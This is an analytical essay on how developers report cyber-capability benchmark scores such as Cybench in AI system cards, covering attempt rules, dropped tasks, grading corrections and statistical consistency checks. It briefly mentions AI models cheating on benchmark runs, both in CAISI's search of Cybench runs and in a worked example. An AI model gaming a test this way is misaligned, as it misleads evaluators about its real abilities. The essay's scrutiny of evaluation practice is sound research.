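The score for Opus 4.5 fell from 82% on 39 tasks in November to 79% on 37 tasks in February. If the 37 tasks are a subset of the 39, dropping two tasks that the model always solved could have lowered its score only to about 80.5%. Correcting false failures would have raised the score, so that cannot explain the fall either. Anthropic reported the 79% without comment.

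Opus 4.5's score could have fallen from 82% to 79% because a second set of runs was slightly less lucky. With 30 attempts at each of 37 tasks, the standard error from luck is at most about 1.2 points, so a fall of two or three points between two sets of runs would be only somewhat unusual. The 82% may instead have come from whichever snapshot of Opus 4.5 did best, and the 79% from the released version. Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% in both cards, as expected if it had solved the two dropped tasks about 60% of the time.

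The sets may also not be nested. To see whether different task lists alone could produce all three scores for Opus 4.5, one can calculate what each implies about the full set of 40:

| Card | Score | Possible score on all 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 82% of 39 | 80% to 82% |
| February 2026 | 79% of 37 | 73% to 81% |
| April 2026 | 89% of 35 | 78% to 90% |

All three scores could come from a single set of results if Opus 4.5 scored about 80% on the full set, but this would require an unlikely combination of task changes. The three tasks missing in February would have to be ones that Opus 4.5 nearly always solved. In April, at least two of them would have to return, and five tasks that it mostly failed would have to drop out. Anthropic's explanation accounts for the larger change without these coincidences.

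All of these checks depend on each score covering every task Anthropic ran. In its cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic says the score covers "the subset of tasks used for RSP evaluations" (RSP is its Responsible Scaling Policy). This probably means the 39 or 37 tasks, but it could mean fewer, and a list of task names would settle the question.

### Two meanings of 100%

Opus 4.6 has scored 100% on Cybench twice, under different rules. In February, Anthropic reported a pass@1 of 93%, and 100% success with 30 trials (pass@30) on 37 tasks. In April, the chart in the Mythos Preview card showed Opus 4.6 with a pass@1 of 100% on 35 tasks with corrected grading.

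The two figures are easy to confuse, and confusing them can make Mythos Preview look clearly more reliable than Opus 4.6. The April chart scores both models by pass@1 with the same corrected grading and shows no difference between them. AI World, a website, writes that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% on pass@30, "eventually getting there given enough tries", and that Mythos Preview then reached 100% on the first attempt.

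Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tie because both reached the maximum Cybench score, but models with perfect scores can have very different hacking skills. In work before the Mythos Preview card, Opus 4.6 had exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic later turned that work into a formal test, in which Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in about 70% of its attempts. On CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%.

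When pass@1 is 100%, the choice between scoring rules does not matter, but the number of attempts still affects the strength of the evidence from a perfect score. Ten successes in ten attempts at a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 successes in 30 attempts, the limit falls to about 10%.

### Which scores can be compared

Scores are easiest to compare when one tester produced them at the same time. The April chart includes three older models with 30 attempts each on the same 35 tasks, so it is good evidence that Opus 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6, which did slightly worse than Opus 4.6. xAI reports Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Thinking in the same card but doesn't give the number of attempts, so a reader cannot judge whether the four-point gap between them is more than luck.

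When one developer uses different subsets, the bounds on the full 40-task scores can sometimes still show which model did better. Opus 4.5's 82% on 39 tasks implies a full-set score between 80% and 82%, and Opus 4.6's 93% on 37 tasks implies one between 86% and 94%. These ranges do not overlap, so missing tasks cannot explain the newer model's lead of 4 to 14 points. The size of the lead is approximate because the grading errors may have lowered one model's score more than the other's.

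Comparisons between testers are much weaker, even when both use all 40 tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' test and 20% in Princeton's, while Llama 3.1 405B solved 7.5% in the first and none in the second. Each tester ran these models once, so luck may explain part of the differences, but the software around the model and the limits on its output can easily matter as much. A more expensive run doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Princeton's run of GPT-4.5 cost about $266 and solved 17.5% of the tasks, while o3-mini solved 25% for about $6.

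| Scores | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in the April 2026 card | Direct |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the two February 2026 cards | Direct, if the 37 tasks were the same |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Thinking in xAI's November 2025 card | Direct, but with an unknown margin of error |
| Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Within bounds |
| Opus 4.6's pass@30 in February and its pass@1 in April | None, because the rule, tasks and grading all changed |
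| Claude 3.7 Sonnet at Princeton and Opus 4.5 at Anthropic | None, because the testers and setups differ |
| Grok 4.20 at xAI and Mythos Preview at Anthropic | None that gives the size of the gap |

The last pair matters because xAI based a safety conclusion on this kind of comparison. It wrote that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on Cybench and that it therefore did not believe the model substantially increased cybersecurity risk. xAI listed no other developer's score, so readers have to look up those scores and compare figures that different testers produced in different ways.

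The conclusion is probably right. Opus 4.6 was already available to the public, and even if it had failed all three tasks that Anthropic did not run, it would still have solved 86% of the full set in February. The difference between 53% and 86% is too large for missing tasks to explain, as long as xAI ran most of the 40. A weak agent setup at xAI could explain much of it, though, and a rule-out has to exclude that possibility. xAI also tested Grok 4.20 only in its single-agent mode, although customers can also use a multi-agent mode. xAI would have made a stronger case by reporting Cybench results for both modes, along with the agent software and attempt limits.

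Government institutes could provide a neutral comparison, but they have mostly published other results. AISI tested Mythos Preview on its own set of capture-the-flag tasks and reported average success at each level of difficulty. CAISI spent a week testing Opus 4.6 on hundreds of hacking challenges, and Anthropic's account of that work gives no Cybench score. CAISI has also run Cybench and searched those runs for cheating, but the share of runs with cheating does not measure ability.

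### What happens when websites copy the scores

Websites that collect results tend to omit the test conditions. LLM Stats ranks Mythos Preview at 100% above Grok 4.1 Thinking at 39% and gives their average as 0.695. It labels both results as self-reported, but it describes both as an "unguided success rate", a term only xAI uses. The average is not meaningful because it combines results from two models, two testers and two sets of tasks, one of unknown size.

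AI World puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 17% and Anthropic's later scores for the Opus models into one series. The 17% is close to Princeton's result from two cheap runs on all 40 tasks. For its scores, Anthropic used its own agent software and made 30 attempts at a subset of the tasks. Models improved a great deal over that year, but that improvement has been measured less precisely than the series suggests.

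Reports of Cybench results can differ in both the number of tasks and the scores. Cybench has 40 tasks, but the newsletter kenhuangus describes it as a benchmark of 35 challenges, so its readers would not know that Mythos Preview's perfect score leaves out five tasks. If the model failed all five, its score on the full benchmark would be 87.5%. The tracker TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, while Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both list it at 60%. Each figure may be correct for its own setup.

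Scores can also be reported without their scoring rule. A Stanford database holds Cybench results for eight models on all 40 tasks, but it records partial credit. In the 2024 paper, o1-preview scored 46.8% on that measure. A reader who mistook this for a success rate would conclude that o1-preview nearly matched Grok 4.20.

### What newer cards use instead

Anthropic called Cybench saturated in February 2026, said in April that it was no longer informative enough about the strongest models, and then removed it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 has four other tests in its place. These results are without safeguards:

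| Test | Tasks and attempts | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws, 1 attempt each | Target flaw reproduced | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in a browser engine, 3 trials | Average flags out of 16 | 5.02 | 9.55 |
| Firefox exploits | 50 crash categories, 5 trials each | Full exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| Firefox exploits | Same trials | At least control of a processor register | 68.8% | 86.8% |
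| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 program entry points, attempts not stated | Control over what the program runs next | 0 targets | 12 targets |

The new tests are harder than Cybench, and most of them clearly separate Mythos Preview from Opus 4.8. Their results still depend on all the same choices about scoring and task selection. Partial credit greatly narrows the gap between the models on the Firefox test, where Mythos Preview produced about eight times as many full exploits as Opus 4.8 but scored only about a quarter higher when partial successes were counted.

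The Firefox results also show how easily tasks and attempts get mixed up. Opus 4.8 found a full exploit in 8.8% of trials, according to the caption of Anthropic's chart, but Anthropic's text says 8.8% "of targets". The trial count fits theCAPTION's reading, since 8.8% of the 250 trials is exactly 22, while 8.8% of the 50 crash categories would be 4.4. Those 22 successes could come from as few as 5 categories or as many as 22. If Anthropic had credited a category whenever at least one of its five trials succeeded, the score could have been anywhere from 10% to 44%.

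ExploitBench comes in two versions. One of them, AutoNudge, adds prompts that push a model to use its whole budget or to finish before the budget runs out. The prompts raised Opus 4.8's average from 5.02 to 5.45 flags and lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 3.37 to 3.17, which widened the gap between the two models from 1.65 to 2.28 flags. In its post on exploit tests, Anthropic reports both the highest level a model reached in three trials and the average across trials. It also gave its transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. None of the developers' Cybench scores in the table had this check.

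A table of scores should also have a column showing whether safeguards were on. Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0% when Anthropic's default safeguards were switched on. Comparing that 1.0% with another developer's score without safeguards would be very misleading.

xAI has adopted a different test. Its card for Grok 4.6, xAI's *Model Card* (2026), includes results on one called HackerBench v0.2. The company published the card on 12 August 2026 and corrected the HackerBench results five days later. Because xAI recorded the correction in a changelog, anyone who had copied the first figures can at least find out that they changed.

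## How to detect these choices in a system card

xAI's changelog is one of several places where a developer may record a scoring choice, often far from the score it affects. A reader who collects these details can often work out how a developer calculated a score, and sometimes finds that the stated method could not have produced it. The work takes a system card, a description of the original test and a calculator.

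1. Find the conditions. Look in the setup paragraph, the figure captions, the footnotes and the changelog for the number of attempts, the number of tasks run and the help the model got.
2. Compare the number of tasks with the number in the original test.
3. Work back from the percentage to the denominator.
4. Look up the same older model in successive cards. If its score changed, something in the testing probably changed too.
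5. Calculate the lowest and highest scores that the other developer's attempt rule and task set would allow, using the bounds from the sections on repeated attempts and missing tasks.
6. Call two scores different only if those ranges do not overlap and the gap between them is larger than luck would produce.

The scoring conditions are easy to miss. In its cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives the attempt rule for its whole hacking suite in one sentence, at the end of a paragraph about the model's software tools and before any of the scores. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains that in ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, a judge model decides whether each exploit used the intended flaw. The judge is always the same model as the one being tested, so each bar in the chart has a different grader, which the chart doesn't show.

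Percentages reported for the same benchmark can measure different things. OpenAI advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, but a reader can't compare that with Opus 5's result without knowing what the 100% measures. The Opus 5 card supports at least three percentages. With prompts to keep trying, the model captured an average of 10.14 of 16 flags, or 63%. It scored 70% on a measure that apparently combines the flags from three trials at each flaw. It also produced 99 complete exploits, which is 24% of 410 runs if Anthropic made five runs per flaw both with and without the prompts.

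ExploitBench also gives an example of the fourth step. With the extra prompts, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.45 flags in its own card and 5.56 in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic had raised the number of trials per flaw from three to five, so a change of this size is expected. Opus 4.5's Cybench score rose from 79% to 89%, which is too large a change to explain this way. It rose mainly because the grading was corrected.

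### Working back to the denominator

The third step, borrowed from psychology, is to check whether a reported mean is possible given the number of ratings. If 20 people each rate something with a whole number, the mean must be a multiple of 0.05. It can be 3.45 or 3.50, but a reported mean of 3.47 must be a mistake. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) named this check "granularity-related inconsistency of means" and applied it to 260 psychology articles. Only 71 reported their data in a form that could be tested. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

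If a model gets one attempt at each of 40 tasks, its capability score is a multiple of 2.5%, so the score rounded to a whole percentage can't end in 1, 4, 6 or 9. xAI reported 39% for Grok 4.1 Thinking on Cybench, which can't come from one attempt at each of the 40 tasks.

xAI also reported 43% for Grok 4 in the same card, which narrows the possibilities. If xAI gave both models one attempt at each task in the same set, the set must have had 23 or 28 tasks, the only sizes up to 40 that can produce both percentages. xAI seems unlikely to have left out 12 or more tasks without mentioning it. Two attempts at each of the 40 tasks would also fit both scores.

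The check quickly loses power as attempts increase. With *N* tasks and *n* attempts at each, possible scores are 100/(*N* × *n*) percentage points apart. Once that step is smaller than the rounding unit, every reported score is possible. On a 40-task test, three attempts per task make every whole percentage possible. With 30 attempts, the step is 0.08 points, so the check can't rule out even a score given to one decimal place. Anthropic's average of 21.24 solved problems out of 45 was recognizable as impossible for ten trials only because it was given to two decimal places.

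The check also assumes that each attempt scores 0 or 1. It does not work for partial credit or weighted averages. A pass@k score estimated with Chen and colleagues' formula has a different set of possible values.

Many results cannot be checked. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) tried to reconstruct the counts of right and wrong answers behind 2,456 published results from classifiers. For 823 of them, about a third, the original papers had reported too little for this. Consistency checks on the results found 262 errors.

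### Two totals for one set of challenges

The hacking chapters of the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards contain a mismatch that takes only addition to find. Anthropic describes each category of capture-the-flag challenge in words, with a count, and then shows a figure with the number solved "out of" a total. The descriptions and the figures disagree in every category:

| Category | Described in both cards | Counted in the Opus 4.5 figures | Counted in the Opus 4.6 figures | Solved by Opus 4.6 |
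|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Binary exploitation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Network | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 50 | 49 | 45 |

A typo is unlikely, because the descriptions also divide the challenges by difficulty, and those counts add up to the stated totals. For example, the 15 web challenges are 11 easy, two medium and two hard.

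Missing Cybench tasks explain little of the gap. Anthropic includes Cybench's tasks in these categories and reports that it did not run one of them for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. But the web, cryptography, exploitation and reverse-engineering figures are ten challenges short in both cards. The network figures include more challenges than the description does. The Opus 4.5 card mentions a separate group of "cyber-harness" network challenges, and Anthropic may have added some of these to the figure.

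The simplest explanation for the rest is that the descriptions come from an earlier, larger version of the suite. The two cards repeat them almost word for word, so nobody seems to have updated them. If so, the figures are right. Alternatively, the text may be right and Anthropic may not have run ten of the challenges.

In the four categories where the figures appear to leave out challenges, Opus 4.6 solved 40 of the 44 shown, or 91%. If the suite really has 54 challenges in those categories, the model's score on all of them would be between 74% and 93%, depending on how many of the other ten it solved. For binary exploitation, the score in the figure is 71%, but the score on the full set could be anywhere from 56% to 78%.

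The mismatch therefore proves that the descriptions and the results cover different sets of challenges, but not that anyone removed challenges to change the result, or even that the result changed. No formal decision depended on the result, because Anthropic had not set a threshold for hacking.

Anthropic counts the Cybench tasks in both the suite's pass@30 scores and the pass@1 average. Given 30 attempts at each Cybench task that Anthropic ran, Opus 4.6 solved every one at least once, so the four challenges in the suite that it never solved must come from elsewhere. Cybench has 16 cryptography tasks. If Anthropic ran them all and put them in its cryptography category, they account for all 16 of the model's successes there, and the model failed the only two challenges from other sources. The score of 16 out of 18 would then give almost no information about how the model does on private cryptography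 challenges.

### When a gap is smaller than the noise

A model that repeats a test will rarely get exactly the same score. If its average success rate is *P*, the standard error from luck, a measure of the typical size of this variation, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N\,n}}$$

It reaches this maximum when the model has the same chance of success on every task. The table applies the formula to two models that each score around 50% on a 40-task test. If the models were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap larger than the one in the last column about one time in 20.

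| Attempts per task | Largest standard error of one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 points | 22 points |
| 4 | 4.0 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 30 | 1.4 points | 4 points |

With one attempt per task, a difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be luck in the worst case. At the other extreme, if a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, luck plays no part in its score. Real models fall somewhere in between, so a gap larger than eight tasks is good evidence of a real difference, but a smaller gap is not evidence that the models are equal.

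More attempts at the same 40 tasks reduce only the effect of luck on the score for those tasks. A reader who wants to know about hacking in general has to treat the tasks as a sample too. A model that always solves 20 of them might score 15 points higher or lower on another 40 tasks of the same kind. Even that margin may be too small, because competition organisers did not choose their tasks as a random sample of real attacks.

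Requiring the two scores' margins for luck not to overlap is too strict a test of whether luck could explain the gap between them. With one attempt per task, each score has a margin of about 15 points, so the scores would have to be 31 points apart, but a gap of 22 points is enough to exceed their combined margin. It is better to calculate the bounds for missing tasks first and then compare the remaining gap with the combined margin.

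### GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 on CyScenarioBench

Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 11 challenges from CyScenarioBench, its set of long hacking scenarios. Anthropic tested its Opus 5 on nine, which it names, with the model's safeguards turned off.

| | GPT-5.4 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Irregular | Anthropic |
| Challenges | 11 | 9 |
| Attempts per challenge, by calculation | At least 4 | At least 27, probably 30 |
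| Solved at least once | 5 of 11 (45%) | Not stated |
| Average success rate | 11% | 33.7% |

Anthropic writes that Opus 5 "completed 33.7% of all challenges", but according to the figure caption, 33.7% is the solve rate averaged across the nine challenges. It can't be the share of challenges completed, because three out of nine is 33.3% and four is 44.4%. The right comparison is therefore with GPT-5.4's average of 11%. Using GPT-5.4's 45% instead would make it look as though GPT-5.4 had done better.

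The 33.7% figure also sets a minimum for the number of attempts Anthropic made, which the card does not state. With nine challenges and the same number of attempts at each, a third of the runs is always a whole number, so a rate of 33.7% needs at least one success beyond that third. One extra success must add less than about 0.42 points for the rate to round to 33.7%, which takes more than 240 runs, or at least 27 attempts per challenge.

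The same chart shows scores of 24.4%, 47.0% and 3.3% for three other models. Those scores rule out 27, 28 and 29 attempts per challenge. Thirty attempts would fit all four models, with 91, 66, 127 and 9 successes in 270 runs. The check still works at 30 attempts here because there are only nine challenges and Anthropic reported scores to one decimal place.

The fourth step has no earlier Anthropic score to draw on, because Anthropic added CyScenarioBench to its cards with Opus 5. For the fifth step, if the nine challenges are among the 11 that Irregular used, GPT-5.4's average of 11% is equivalent to solving about 1.2 of those 11. Even if all of that came from the nine, its score on them would be at most 14%, which leaves a gap of about 20 points.

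Chance can't explain that gap. If Irregular made only four attempts per challenge, the combined margin of error for the two scores would be about 13 points, and more attempts would make it smaller. Missing challenges don't explain Opus 5's higher score either, so under the sixth step the scores count as different.

This doesn't show that Opus 5 is the better hacker, because Irregular may have used different agent software, instructions or time limits from Anthropic's, and those affect long scenarios more than short ones. The bounds also don't hold if Irregular replaced some challenges between the two tests. Anthropic named its nine challenges, so Irregular could resolve part of this uncertainty by publishing GPT-5.4's results on them.

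### How often the details are missing

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, measured how well public test results are documented. They combined a community database of results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, which gave them 101,955 results for 5,816 models as of June 2026. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test.

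For most tests, the basic details were only the temperature and the maximum output length. Tests in which a model acts over many steps also needed an evaluation plan and limits, and the database had neither for any of them. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

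The 96.5% figure is weaker evidence about attempts and omitted tasks, because Reuel and colleagues did not include either among the basic details. A result could pass their check without stating whether it was pass@1 or pass@30, and a card that fully explained its attempt rule could fail because it omitted the temperature. Some details may also be missing only from the database, because a program that copies a score from a leaderboard can easily miss a condition that the developer stated in a footnote.

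The researchers also looked for disagreement between organisations. They found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups (51.9%). Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had more than one reporter, and 7.2% of those pairs showed a difference above 5%. The 7.2% is much lower than the 51.9% because it is a share of all pairs with several reporters, and presumably most of those pairs had no metric that two reporters had both used.

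The threshold does not account for luck. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks and two testers each run the tasks once, their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about 58% of the time. Luck matters much less on larger benchmarks, and it could not explain why reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Wrong matches could also create false disagreements, since Reuel and colleagues warn that their software can confuse benchmarks with similar names. In one of their examples, one organisation reported that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on a knowledge test, while another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The paper's own totals also differ slightly, with 101,843 results in the abstract and 101,955 in the text, which suggests that mismatches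 can easily arise by accident.

Sometimes even the metric is missing from published results. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, then tried to summarise the published results of three models on a standard form. They entered no metric for 6 of 11 capability benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Their form would help with that problem, but it has no field for the number of attempts or omitted tasks, so a developer would have to put those in the footnotes.

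### What only task-level results can reveal

The checks so far can find contradictions, but they can't confirm that a consistent score is right. Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 tasks, or 75%. The tester then drops four tasks that the model failed and counts three successes as failures because the model cheated. The score is now 27 of 36, which is also 75%. If the developer publishes only the percentage, readers can't detect either decision.

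An average also doesn't show whether a model solves the same few tasks every time or has some chance of solving every task, and the bounds for pass@k don't show this either.

Task-level results would also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two models attempt each of 40 tasks once and score 50% and 60%, solving 20 and 24 tasks. If the higher-scoring model solved every task the other did and four more, luck would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. If instead 20 tasks were solved by only one of the models, 12 by the higher-scoring model and 8 by the other, luck would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

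A developer could make most of these choices visible by publishing a table with a row for each task and a column for each attempt. The table would include excluded tasks and runs, with the reason for each exclusion. For a private test, the developer could replace task names with code numbers that stay the same from card to card. Outsiders would still need transcripts to find cheating that the developer missed, and a record of every test run to know whether the developer had published only its preferred results.
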